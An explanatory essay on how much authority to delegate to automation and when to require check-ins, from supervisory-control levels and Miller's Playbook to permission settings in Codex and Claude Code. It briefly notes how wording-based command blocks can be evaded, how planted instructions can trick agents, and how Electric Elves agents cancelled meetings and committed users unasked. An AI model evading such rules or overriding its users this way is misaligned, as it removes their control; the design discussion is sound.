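# Delegating control to automation: how much authority to give and when to require a check-in

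## Supervising automation: the background

Delegating control to automation means giving a machine a task and some authority to decide how to do it. The machine may be an autopilot, a drone, a factory robot or an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. The person who hands over the task is the supervisor, and the machine, program or person that receives it is the subordinate. The supervisor must decide how much the subordinate may do on its own and when it must check in by reporting what it has done, leaving time for a veto or asking for approval. A machine with too little authority saves hardly any work, but one with too much may continue a mistake for a long time before anyone notices.

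Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were asking these questions decades before AI agents existed. They call the supervisor's side of the arrangement supervisory control.

### One operator and four drones

In supervisory control, a person works through a computer, now and then giving commands to a process and receiving feedback from it. This is roughly the definition used in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an MIT report written for Boeing. In the report's experiment, for example, one operator managed four highly autonomous simulated drones that had to destroy a fixed set of targets within a limited time.

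The operator's job consists of five functions, usually performed in a cycle. The operator first plans which drone should go to which target, and by when, then instructs the computer by entering the plan (Mitchell and colleagues call this "teaching"). While the drones fly, the operator monitors them for errors and failures, and intervenes when a plan has run its course or the computer needs help, for instance when a drone is going to be late and a later time on target must be requested. Finally, the operator learns from what happened, which should improve the next plan.

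None of this demands constant attention, so one person can look after several machines at once. Mitchell and colleagues compare the operator to an air traffic controller, who can handle many aircraft because the pilots on board do the flying. But the operator's attention is still limited, so a drone that needs a decision while the operator is busy with another has to wait, and it may miss its target if it waits too long.

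The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs, created by automation, in which operators have heavy responsibility but very little to do.

### The ten levels, and what they leave out

The best-known attempt to describe how much a machine does on its own came out of work under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially of their mechanical arms and sensors. A robot that could do such work entirely alone was not on offer. As Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, recount, Sheridan and Verplank thought that nobody yet understood how to build one for so demanding an environment. They therefore laid out the possibilities between manual control and full automation, in ten levels. The short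 version that later writers usually reproduce runs like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
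| 7 | Acts, and must then inform the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves (management by consent), whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it (management by exception).

This list lost much of its detail as it came into general use. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table filled three pages, with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, and arrows running between them. Its title confined the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant that the computer handled one step alone, not a whole mission. Later researchers nevertheless applied the scale to whole systems of people and machines. Sheridan remarked years afterwards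 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a proper ladder. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few. If the person has no other way of finding out which options exist, this filtering may settle the matter before the person has seen anything. It is then not obvious that the computer has less power than at some higher level, even though its help seems modest.

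Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised the scheme by dividing the work into four classes of function: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each class gets its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A drone might film an area and pick out the vehicles in the pictures on its own, propose one of them as a target, and fire only when the operator approves. Describing that drone reasonably well takes four numbers rather than one. The model was meant to give designers a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It started from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

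In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Christopher Miller argues that the original ten levels describe the relation between person and machine but give little detail about what either is doing. Level 7, for example, covers both a drone that picks its own altitude and then reports it and a drone that picks its own target and then reports it. The 2000 revision partly specifies the task, but in Miller's view its four classes are only coarse groups of more specific tasks, which a designer could list separately. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005), a drone-control design, took a step in that direction by defining separate levels for four of the operator's jobs: allocation, route planning, image analysis, and weapon control.

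Miller treats the resources that a supervisor hands over as a separate dimension from tasks and authority, because two subordinates with the same task and the same level of authority can still differ in what they may use. One may be allowed to use a single drone without asking, and another a whole squadron.

### Who changes the division of work

The level of automation can change during a task. The operator of the four drones might want to approve every turn during a difficult approach, but want only an occasional report on the way home. The literature calls automation "adaptive" when the machine changes the division of work during the task, and "adaptable" when the person does.

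In the early 1980s, the US Air Force began developing technology that would adapt information and automation to the person using it, according to *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006). When the operator is overloaded, such a system can take over more of the work without the operator having to use attention to arrange it. But the operator may then be unsure who is doing what.

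The RoboFlag experiments illustrate the adaptable kind. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, had people supervise up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opposing robots. Participants steered by setting waypoints, by calling "plays" (ready-made behaviours that the robots carried out themselves), or by both. When both were available, participants chose how much to leave to the robots.

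The power to change the division is called "invocation authority". The person can hold it, the computer can hold it, or they can share it, with each approving the other's suggestions. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* cites earlier findings that who holds it affects people's performance, understanding of the situation and workload. The distinction is therefore worth keeping, though writers do not always keep it. Miller's Air Force paper has "adaptive automation" in its title but describes a system in which the operator moves between levels at will. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a contractor, used the label "adaptive delegation interfaces" for a proposal by Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman that combines the two ideas, with an interface that responds to context and an operator who still tasks the automation explicitly. Miller and Parasuraman (2007)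 use just the term "delegation interfaces" in the subtitle of the proposal itself, *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*.

### Miller's requirements for delegation

Delegation, as Miller understands it, belongs on the adaptable side, because the person decides what to hand over. His fullest list of what it involves is in another paper of 2005. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, had presented an earlier version at a NATO workshop on uninhabited military vehicles, held in Leiden in June 2003. The problem was how a soldier who might at the same moment be searching a building or avoiding fire could stay in charge of several unmanned vehicles. Miller's answer was that people have been directing other independent actors for millennia (the actors were other people), and that we could do worse than to copy how they do it. He lists six requirements:

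1. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility for what the team achieves, and keeps enough authority to match.
2. The supervisor can give instructions at any level of detail, from loose guidelines to exact orders, as far as the subordinate's capabilities allow.
3. The subordinate knows the field of work well and can do a good deal in it. The more it knows and can do, the more the supervisor can pass on to it, decisions included.
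4. The supervisor knows what the subordinate can and cannot do, and avoids giving it tasks beyond its abilities. Where there is doubt, the supervisor gives more explicit instructions and watches more closely.
5. The two share a language for instructions. It has to be easy to use, suit different situations and time pressures, and refer directly to tasks, goals and constraints.
6. The act of delegating defines a "window of control authority" within which the subordinate may act. The authority may be partial, so that the subordinate must check in before it takes certain actions or uses certain resources, but the more authority it has, the more work the supervisor saves.

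A prototype of Miller's illustrates the second requirement. An operator could make as few as five selections on a screen to produce a workable plan for several combat drones to attack an airfield. The operator could also specify the mission piece by piece, down to behaviours that the aircraft's control software could execute directly.

The fourth and sixth requirements matter most for deciding how much to delegate. Each act of delegation sets a window, which combines "space" and authority. The space is the tasks, resources and options that the subordinate receives, and the authority is how far the subordinate may decide and act there without going back to the supervisor. The supervisor can set a different window each time, and has reason to, because the subordinate will be good at some tasks and may not be good at others. Miller concludes that the supervisor can hand over more or less space,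 and more or less authority within it.

The operator with four drones might let the automation plan routes for all of them without her approval, but control the weapons of only one, with her approval for each shot. Adding a second drone's weapons on the same terms would enlarge the space. Dropping the approval requirement for the first drone's shots would raise the authority without changing the space. These choices are separate, so a supervisor who is nervous about one can still make the other.

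Miller expects either choice to save her work. In his Air Force paper, he argues that operators generally save work by handing over higher-level tasks, and that delegation without any authority saves none. But he reasons from how people delegate to one another, and he had little other evidence when he drew up the six requirements. His systems were only proofs of concept that had not been rigorously tested with human operators, and the RoboFlag experiments were still awaiting publication. He also concedes that a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can cause more work than it saves. Sheridan and Verplank were warier still. In a 1978 passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, they predicted that more sophisticated computers would take over some human functions and place greater demands on others.

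### Authority, ability and responsibility

Discussions of "autonomous" machines often confuse authority, ability, and responsibility. Authority is what the subordinate may do without checking with the supervisor. Ability is what the subordinate can do acceptably well. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome, and under Miller's first requirement it stays with the supervisor.

People confuse authority with ability partly because the word "autonomy" covers both. Johnson and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, or getting by without help, from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room unassisted is self-sufficient, while the Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. They apply the distinction to a slightly altered version of level 6 on the ten-level scale, in which the computer finds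 the options, selects one and carries it out, but takes each step only when the human asks for it or approves it. This machine sits near the middle of the scale, even though it is fully autonomous in ability, since it can do every part of the task, and has no autonomy in authority.

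## What is handed over: tasks, resources and limits

In his Air Force paper, Miller uses separate scales for the two main parts of a space, the task and the resources. He calls the breadth of the task its level of abstraction. "Photograph that target" is more abstract than "fly to this waypoint" because it leaves more for the subordinate to work out. Resources come in groups, from one sensor on one drone up to all the drones of a company, so he uses the term "level of aggregation" for how much the subordinate may use.

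### A trip to Los Angeles

Miller illustrates delegation with a business trip. A boss can tell an assistant "Get me to LAX on Monday" (the Los Angeles airport), or give detailed instructions to book a flight for Monday, use a particular website because it is cheaper, try for a non-stop, and arrange a car and a hotel. The short instruction is more abstract and leaves more decisions to the assistant. The boss may also let the assistant make $5,000 decisions on the company's credit, or require approval for every decision over $100.

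The boss can change the instruction and the spending limit separately. With the short instruction and $5,000, the assistant chooses how to travel and pays for it. If the boss lowers the limit to $100, the assistant still plans the whole trip but has to check with the boss before buying almost any part of it. With the detailed instruction and $5,000, the assistant can pay for everything but has little left to decide.

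The example is slightly untidy because its $100 threshold limits both the amount of money and the assistant's authority over it. The assistant can spend more than $100 after asking, which a $100 budget would not allow. Miller's scheme allows for this because it assigns separate levels of authority to the task and to the resources. A supervisor therefore has to set the task, the resources, and the level of authority over each. For instance, a subordinate might be free to use its own company's drone but need permission each time to use the battalion's.

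Miller concedes that the dimensions are not entirely independent. Broader tasks usually involve more equipment, but a supervisor can easily hand over a broad task without enough resources to do it. Miller expects the subordinate either to find a plan that fits the resources or to explain why it cannot.

A broad task also contains narrower ones. Miller works through a task named "Overfly target", in which a drone with a suitable sensor flies close enough to a target to take pictures of it. The drone has to get airborne, fly to the target, photograph it and return. Flying to the target consists of a series of flights between waypoints. Getting airborne may mean launching a drone or requisitioning one already in the air. A supervisor who hands over "Overfly target" hands over all of these choices, except any that she restricts.

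### Five ways of instructing

Naming a task is only one way to define the space in which a subordinate may act. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each of which gives the subordinate a particular duty. The examples below are for an attack on an airfield, except the last, which comes from a communications network.

| Instruction | Example | The subordinate's duty |
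|---|---|---|
| A goal | Put this airfield out of use | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Carry out the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Things to avoid | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid them if possible, and report if not |
| Things to include | Pass through this staging point | Do or achieve them if possible, and report if not |
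| Priorities | Reconnaissance matters more than routine weather data | Get the best result it can by that measure |

A goal and a plan can sound almost the same, but they require different things of a subordinate. Suppose the airline cancels the Monday flight to Los Angeles. An assistant told to get the boss there on Monday should look for another flight, or perhaps a train, while one told to book that particular flight can no longer follow the plan and should report back. If the flight instead runs but lands too late for the meeting, the assistant who booked it as ordered has still done what the plan required.

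Four of the five duties include reporting when the subordinate cannot comply. The supervisor does not have to schedule these reports, but she depends on the subordinate to notice the difficulty. Miller lists no such duty for priorities, presumably because one option always scores at least as well as the rest, so the subordinate can always choose one. But if every option is bad, a subordinate given only priorities will pick the least bad one and continue, and the supervisor may not hear about it.

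Supervisors can combine the five, and usually will. In 2005 Miller had not yet built a system that accepted all of them. His mission-planning prototypes accepted plans and things to include. Accepting things to avoid would have needed little more than a way for the operator to enter them. Accepting goals would have needed a somewhat larger change, because the software stored the actions that make up a task but did not separately store their purpose.

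### An airfield-denial mission in Playbook

Those prototypes belong to a design named Playbook, after a sports team's book of prepared moves. A quarterback can start a complicated manoeuvre by calling its name, because the other players have learned it and can adapt it to what is happening on the field. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) gives the fullest account of how to do the same with unmanned aircraft. The operator and a planning program work from a shared "task model", which sets out the tasks the aircraft can perform, the smaller tasks inside each, their required order, and the points at which there is a choice.

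The operator of the prototype starts with three types of mission and chooses, say, airfield denial. According to the task model, such a mission has an approach, an attack and a return, and may also include an attack on the enemy's air defences. This is not yet enough to fly on. A commander could not brief human pilots by saying "Let's do an airfield denial mission today" and leaving the room, and the software likewise requires four more items:

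- the target
- the home base
- a staging point
- a rendezvous point

The operator usually picks these four items on a map. With the choice of mission, that makes five selections, which is presumably where Miller's minimum of five comes from. Any plan the software produces must include the four items. The operator can then press a button marked "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planning program, including which aircraft go, what route they take, whether they fly in formation, and whether anyone deals with the air defences.

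Or she can go on to choose the aircraft herself, specify the approach in more detail by requiring the aircraft to fly in formation rather than dispersed, limit the altitude at take-off, and fix the waypoints. Each instruction rules out some of the plans the software could otherwise produce. The planner can remove menu options that her earlier choices have made impossible, so the menus shrink as she goes. If no workable plan is left, for example because the target is farther away than the fuel allows, the planner reports the problem to her.

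Miller and colleagues also describe a simplified task model for a ground attack. The aircraft may or may not assemble before flying to the objective. The mission may leave the air defences alone or suppress them with artillery, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. With two options for assembly and four for the air defences, these choices alone allow eight outlines. An operator who orders a decoy reduces them to two. If she also orders the aircraft to assemble, one remains, although the route and speed may still be open.

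Miller and colleagues point out that a complete plan would be nearly useless. It would have to specify details such as a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second, and it would be out of date before take-off. The only practical examples of complete plans are records of missions that have already flown. Delegation therefore nearly always relies on a partial plan, and the supervisor has to decide how detailed to make it.

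A supervisor who stops specifying a task early saves time but leaves the details to the automation. A pilot who tells an unmanned wingman only to "Reconnoiter" an area has authorised any path and speed that fits the instruction. Miller and colleagues expect the right level of detail to differ between supervisors. A lieutenant colonel with many aircraft might be confined to broad instructions, whereas a captain with a few would probably want to review the plan down to its smallest steps.

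The designers also deliberately keep some choices out of the space. The planning software may well be able to choose a target, but they generally require a human to name it. The space can therefore exclude things the subordinate is able to do, and here the designers set that limit in advance for every operator.

### Delegation by policy

An operator planning an airfield attack knows what she wants, but other supervisors have to give instructions long before they know what will happen, and cannot name a goal or a plan. For them, Miller proposes a policy, a set of general statements about which outcomes are worth more than others.

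*Delegation Architectures* gives the worked example of a battlefield communications network with too little bandwidth for everyone. Units keep requesting information, and an automated controller decides which requests to satisfy. The commander cannot judge each request, so she writes rules in advance. Each rule assigns an importance between 0 and 1 to matching requests, and can specify the request's owner and the information's source, destination and content. One rule might assign 0.2 to every request for weather information, while another might assign 0.8 to those that belong to the zone reconnaissance task and need information sent from a certain satellite to a certain division.

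A request from the reconnaissance task can match both rules, so the controller checks the rules in order and uses the first that fits. The commander normally puts the most specific rules at the top, which gives the reconnaissance request 0.8 and all other weather requests 0.2. If she put the general rule first, it would apply to every weather request and the specific rule would never be used. A catch-all rule at the bottom can give a low value, such as 0.1, to any request she did not foresee.

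In a more refined version, the controller can partly fulfill a request. A request's importance is the maximum number of points the controller can earn for it, and the controller earns fewer if, for example, the information arrives late or at low resolution. It can then serve several requests fairly well rather than one perfectly.

A commander's superiors also have policies. In Miller's scheme, the controller matches the request against the rules at each level, going up the chain of command. Each commander can impose her own value, treat it as a ceiling or a floor for the value from below, or blend the two. In Miller's example, the commander closest to the request gives it 0.9. Her superior's rule gives 0.5, and he has chosen to impose his own value, so the value becomes 0.5. The next commander up gives it 0.7 and has chosen to average, so the final importance is (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6.

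How the numbers are combined matters as much as the numbers themselves. The 0.9 has no influence on the final 0.6 because the middle commander replaced it with his own 0.5. If he had treated his 0.5 as a ceiling, the result for this request would have been the same, but a request that arrived with 0.3 would have stayed at 0.3 instead of rising to 0.5.

A policy leaves the subordinate a very wide choice of actions, since it rules nothing out and only makes some choices worth more than others. Miller thinks a commander who can give more specific instructions will generally get closer to what she wants. He would keep policies mainly for situations nobody expected.

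### What AI agents are given today

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) ask what must accompany a task when AI agents receive work from people and pass parts of it on to other agents or people. The Google DeepMind paper proposes a system but reports no trial of it. Much of its description of a task resembles Miller's. The description covers how much detail the supervisor gives about the objective, which resources the task requires (computing power, tools, access to data, human skills), and which operational, ethical or legal limits apply.

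Tomašev and colleagues also consider how easily the supervisor can verify the result and whether anyone can undo the effects. They propose splitting a task until each piece has a result that somebody can check, for example with automated software tests. This conflicts with Miller's advice, because he expects supervisors to save work by handing over broader tasks. The conflict is smaller if software does the splitting, which Tomašev and colleagues allow.

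The agents that people use now are simpler. Two of the best documented are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which both write and run computer programs for users. Lecture slides from UT Austin group the settings of both products under two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", which roughly correspond to space and authority.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for Codex. The "sandbox mode" determines what the agent is technically able to do, and the "approval policy" determines when it must stop and ask. One user might let Codex read files but change nothing, and never require it to ask, which gives it full authority within narrow limits. Another might let it edit files but require it to ask before running any command that is not on a trusted list, which gives it wider limits but less authority within them.

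By default, Codex may read files, and it may edit them and run commands in the folder where the user is working. It must ask before it edits anything elsewhere or uses the network. As with the battalion's drone, the agent can use these resources, but only with permission. Users can extend its editing access to more folders. Some things inside the working folder stay read-only, however, including the record of the project's earlier versions and the folder that holds Codex's configuration.

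A user can limit Codex's internet access by listing the sites it may reach and the sites it may not, and a block always overrides a permission. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy for the company's own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Accounts need different treatment, because an agent that has a password can do whatever the password permits. In the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, the system can use passwords and keys while it installs the software for the job, but it removes them before the agent starts work.

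Claude Code works more like the bandwidth policy. Users write rules that allow an action, refuse it or make the agent ask first, and the rules can apply to a tool, a command, a file, a website or a helper agent. But the order of precedence is different from Miller's. Anthropic explains that the program checks refusals first, then rules that require asking, then permissions, however specific each rule is. Suppose a user refuses all commands to Amazon's cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files. The specific permission would take precedence under Miller's ordering, but in Claude Code the refusal does, so the agent cannot list the files. Supervisors cannot make exceptions to a refusal this way, but they can be sure that no forgotten permission overrides one.

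Both the organisation and the user can set limits on an agent. According to University of Vermont guidance, its users cannot override a refusal set by the organisation. Claude Code's sandbox has separate file limits, however, and the program merges the organisation's with the user's. In the merged limits, permission to read a file overrides a prohibition on reading it, so users can widen their agent's access.

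A rule that blocks a command by its wording can miss a differently worded command that does the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that blocks any command beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared server. The rule does not match if an extra option comes between "git" and "push". Likewise, a rule against reading a file does not stop the agent from running a program that opens the file. For limits that have to hold, Anthropic recommends the sandbox, where the operating system blocks access however the command is worded. In one sandbox mode, the agent can run commands without asking, but commands that need a website outside the permitted list are still subject to the ordinary rules.

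All of these settings limit resources and kinds of action, but none describes the task, which the user gives in ordinary language. According to Anthropic, the program enforces the permission rules, whereas the user's instructions only influence what the model tries to do. A user who asks Codex to fix one bug in one file has set a narrow task, but under the default settings the agent can still edit nearly everything in the working folder. In Playbook, naming the task also limited what the software could do, because the planner could only build plans from the pieces in the task model. Keeping today's agents to a narrow task depends largely on the model following limits that nothing enforces and that the user may not have stated.

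Tomašev and colleagues would close part of this gap by limiting an agent's permissions to what each task needs. They object that MCP, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, gives an agent either full access to a tool or none. They propose a digital token that would, for example, let an agent read one project folder on a shared drive and do nothing else. An agent that delegates part of its task could pass on only the permissions that part needs, and each agent further along could add restrictions. They would keep permissions narrow even for a well-behaved agent, because an outsider can plant instructions in a web page or document that trick it into misusing its legitimate access.

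In a long chain of delegation, the person at the start cannot reasonably inspect the fifth agent. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require an agent, at certain points, either to accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or to stop and ask the human for a fresh transfer of authority.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss AP2, a payment standard for AI agents that uses signed "mandates" to authorise an agent to spend on someone's behalf. A mandate can cap how much the person stands to lose, which makes it a true budget, unlike Miller's $100 threshold. Tomašev and colleagues would also cap the value of transactions for agents that have not yet earned much trust, and require oversight of them. But they note that AP2 has no way to check whether the agent did the job well, or to hold back payment until it has. An agent that booked the Los Angeles flight for the wrong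 Monday could still be well under its limit.

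## How far the subordinate may decide alone, and the kinds of check-in

An assistant with a task and a budget still needs to know which decisions to bring back to the boss. In his Air Force paper, Miller distinguishes seven degrees of authority and suggests that they are clearer categories than the ten-level scale. They apply to any supervisor and subordinate, human or machine.

| Degree | Who plans | Who decides | Who executes | Required contact |
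|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Subordinate | Subordinate | Subordinate | None |
| Inform | Subordinate | Subordinate | Subordinate | A report on what it decided and did |
| Override | Subordinate | Subordinate, unless the supervisor steps in | Subordinate | The same information, in time for her to step in |
| Approval | Subordinate | Supervisor | Subordinate | A plan, or several, for her to accept |
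| Recommend | Subordinate | Supervisor | Whichever of them she chooses | A recommendation |
| Monitor | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor | Criticism and suggestions while she works |
| None | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor | None, because she has not delegated the task |

Miller thinks "report" might be a better name for the second degree, because a supervisor who cannot change anything may as well hear about the work after it is done.

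Override is management by exception, and approval is management by consent. Under override, the subordinate may start at once or after an agreed waiting period in which the supervisor can object. Miller warns that the supervisor may not be able to step in soon enough, and that stepping in may itself make the system unstable. He leaves both problems to her, though he admits that she may need help.

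Approval authority and recommend authority differ only in what happens after the decision. An assistant with approval authority asks the boss whether to book the nine o'clock flight to Los Angeles, and books it if she says yes. An assistant with recommend authority suggests the flight, and the boss may then book it herself. Under monitor authority, the boss starts booking on her own, and the assistant speaks up if she picks the wrong airport.

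Miller's own Playbook prototypes hardly varied how much the software could decide alone. The software worked out a plan within the operator's instructions and submitted it for approval, either before or while carrying it out. The second arrangement is closer to override than to approval, since the aircraft may be on its way before the operator has read the plan.

### One flight, four degrees

A supervisor can give different parts of a job different degrees of authority. In Miller's "Overfly target" task, for example, the subordinate might have approval authority for getting airborne, full authority for the flight out, recommend authority for the photographs, and inform authority for the return.

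The automation would then contact the supervisor three times. First, it asks her to approve a plan for launching a drone. It then flies the drone to the target by any route, without contacting her. At the target, it proposes how to take the pictures, and she decides whether to accept and who operates the camera. It flies the drone home on its own and reports afterwards. This lets her make the choices she cares about without having to follow the flight.

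She can't freely choose all of these settings. If the system gives operators no way to inspect individual flight-control commands, the automation must have "full" or "inform" authority over them. Standing policy can also set an upper limit on the automation's authority, as it does for weapons release, which a human must always approve.

### How a check-in changes the window

Suppose a drone has to photograph twelve sites in a valley. The scope of control, which is one drone, its camera and the valley, stays the same throughout. If the drone only has to report after each site, the reports don't interrupt the period in which it may decide alone, because it never waits for a reply. They mainly help the supervisor decide how much authority to delegate next time.

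A veto period delays the work, but the automation does all of it unless the supervisor intervenes. If the drone gives two minutes' notice before each of its twelve sites and the supervisor never looks at the screen, it still photographs every site, but the mission takes 24 minutes longer.

If the drone needs the supervisor's approval before each of the twelve sites, it can act alone only between approvals. If she takes ten minutes to answer each time, the drone spends two hours waiting, and the pace of the mission depends on her other work.

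One operator hands over three drones and the whole valley but wants to approve every site. Another hands over one drone and one site, with full authority. The first has delegated a much larger space, but her drones never do more than one site's work between approvals, while the second operator's drone finishes its entire job without a check-in. A single scale of autonomy could rank either arrangement higher, depending on whether it measured space or authority.

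The two arrangements also fail differently. If the first operator approves something carelessly, a drone may go anywhere in the valley, whereas the second operator can lose little more than one set of photographs. Frequent approvals shorten the time the subordinate acts alone, but only restricting what it may do limits the damage when the supervisor isn't paying attention. A Codex user makes the second operator's choice by setting the agent to read files but change nothing, and never to ask for approval.

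### What sets off a check-in

The simplest kind of check-in happens at fixed intervals. A subordinate that must report every hour does not have to judge when to report, and the supervisor may notice problems that nobody foresaw. But a fast subordinate can do a lot in an hour, and it may make a mistake before the next report is due.

Approval rules for AI agents usually depend on the kind of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, an agent can read logs and edit the user's project files without asking. It must ask before submitting a workflow or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter the agent's own permissions.

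Rules that require a check-in for certain kinds of action depend on someone classifying the actions correctly. For example, OpenAI says Codex always asks before it uses an outside tool labeled "destructive". This works only if the tool's maker attached the label.

A departure from the plan can also trigger a check-in, such as when a drone strays too far from its route or a trip costs more than estimated. This requires a detailed plan, because a subordinate that has only a goal can change its method completely without triggering this kind of check-in.

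The last trigger is the subordinate's own doubt. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reviews earlier systems that worked roughly this way. One gave control to the user whenever its uncertainty was high. Another compared the expected benefit of asking with that of deciding alone. Others asked when a mistake could do significant harm or when they lacked the ability to decide.

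Having a subordinate check in when it is in doubt can catch problems that no list of actions includes, but a subordinate that is confidently wrong will not ask. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between expressing confidence and being able to tell one's correct judgements from one's mistakes. An agent may express confidence fluently but be bad at telling which of its judgements are correct.

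Separate software can enforce check-ins based on time or a list of actions, and it can often compare progress with an explicit plan, but it cannot as easily make the subordinate doubt itself. A supervisor is therefore safer using the subordinate's doubt to supplement the other triggers rather than replace them.

### Acts that can and cannot be undone

If the supervisor can easily undo an act, she can usually let it happen and review the result later. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent edits files in the working folder without asking. Anthropic's *permission modes* page recommends it to users who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each one.

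Reporting an irreversible action afterward can't prevent it, so the subordinate has to check in first. The kind of action should trigger this check-in, because an hourly report would only sometimes come before the action. Requiring approval is safer here than allowing a veto period, which protects the supervisor only if she is watching. A veto period makes more sense when delay would do serious harm and she could repair most of the damage from a mistake.

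Supervisors can also make more acts reversible. OpenAI advises Codex users to work on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and to save versions often so they can undo changes in small steps. With those precautions, a user can reasonably let the agent edit more without asking.

But restoring the files may not undo what the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, points out that an action's effects may never appear in the finished code. An agent could fix a bug correctly but also send a password to a stranger's website. The user would find nothing wrong in the edited file, and restoring the old version would not undo the leak.

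### When nobody answers

Silence from the supervisor lets an action through under override, but blocks it under approval.

Coding agents mostly stop when they can't get approval for an action. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the user arranged for that approval in advance. Codex can send approval requests to an automated reviewer instead of the user, and it does not run the action if the review times out. In both cases, the downside is usually an unfinished job.

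Stopping sometimes causes problems or is impossible. A drone in the air cannot just stop when its operator fails to answer, so it needs a fallback, such as circling for a while and then flying home. The supervisor has to choose the fallback beforehand, because nobody will be available to choose it when it is needed.

### The meeting scheduler that would not wait

Scerri and colleagues learned about unanswered questions from Electric Elves, a system in their own research group at the University of Southern California. It gave each researcher a software agent named Friday. Friday's hardest regular task was predicting whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user could generally predict this better than Friday could, but might not be available to ask.

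The first version learned from past examples when to ask the user, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. Other people turned up at the meeting room and waited too. The developers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but once the system ran around the clock it produced some dramatic failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
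- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The effect of the five-minute limit depended on where the user was. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations, but an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of an answer stays the same from minute to minute, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations, users would miss the limit about 37% of the time at a workstation and 92% of the time on a handheld. Friday would therefore make nearly all the decisions when the user was away from her desk.

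Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps for making a decision. They write the old rule as H(5)A, meaning that the human has control for five minutes and then the agent takes it. A sequence can also include D, a change in the arrangements with other people. In HDHA, Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting if she does not answer, asks again, and decides alone only if she still does not answer. The delay inconveniences the other attendees, but less than leaving them waiting in the meeting room or cancelling the meeting by mistake.

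To compare strategies, they give a decision at time *t* the value *Q(t) − W(t)*, where *Q* is the expected quality of the decision and *W* is the penalty for keeping everyone waiting. They then average this value over the times at which an answer might come. For H(5)A, they weight the value of each possible answer from the user in the first five minutes by its probability, add these up, and then add the value of Friday's own decision at five minutes multiplied by the probability of no answer. A postponement carries a fixed penalty, but *W* is then calculated as if less time had passed.

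The results depend strongly on the situation. These are some of the values they calculated, in arbitrary units:

| Situation | Friday decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | about −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
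| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | about −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking is well worth it for a small meeting when the user is nearby. For a large meeting when the user is away, Friday gains nothing by asking, and postponing makes matters worse because it disturbs so many people. Waiting indefinitely leads to enormous losses because the model assumes that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. If the harm did not accelerate and the chance of an answer stayed constant, Friday's best choice under the same model would be to keep waiting once it had asked.

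In the working system, Friday used a Markov decision process, a method for calculating the best action in every possible situation, allowing for what may happen next. The calculation took account of where the user was, how often Friday had already postponed the meeting, and how long people had been waiting. It effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could also set their own limits. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and a user could make Friday ask rather than act alone five minutes before a meeting.

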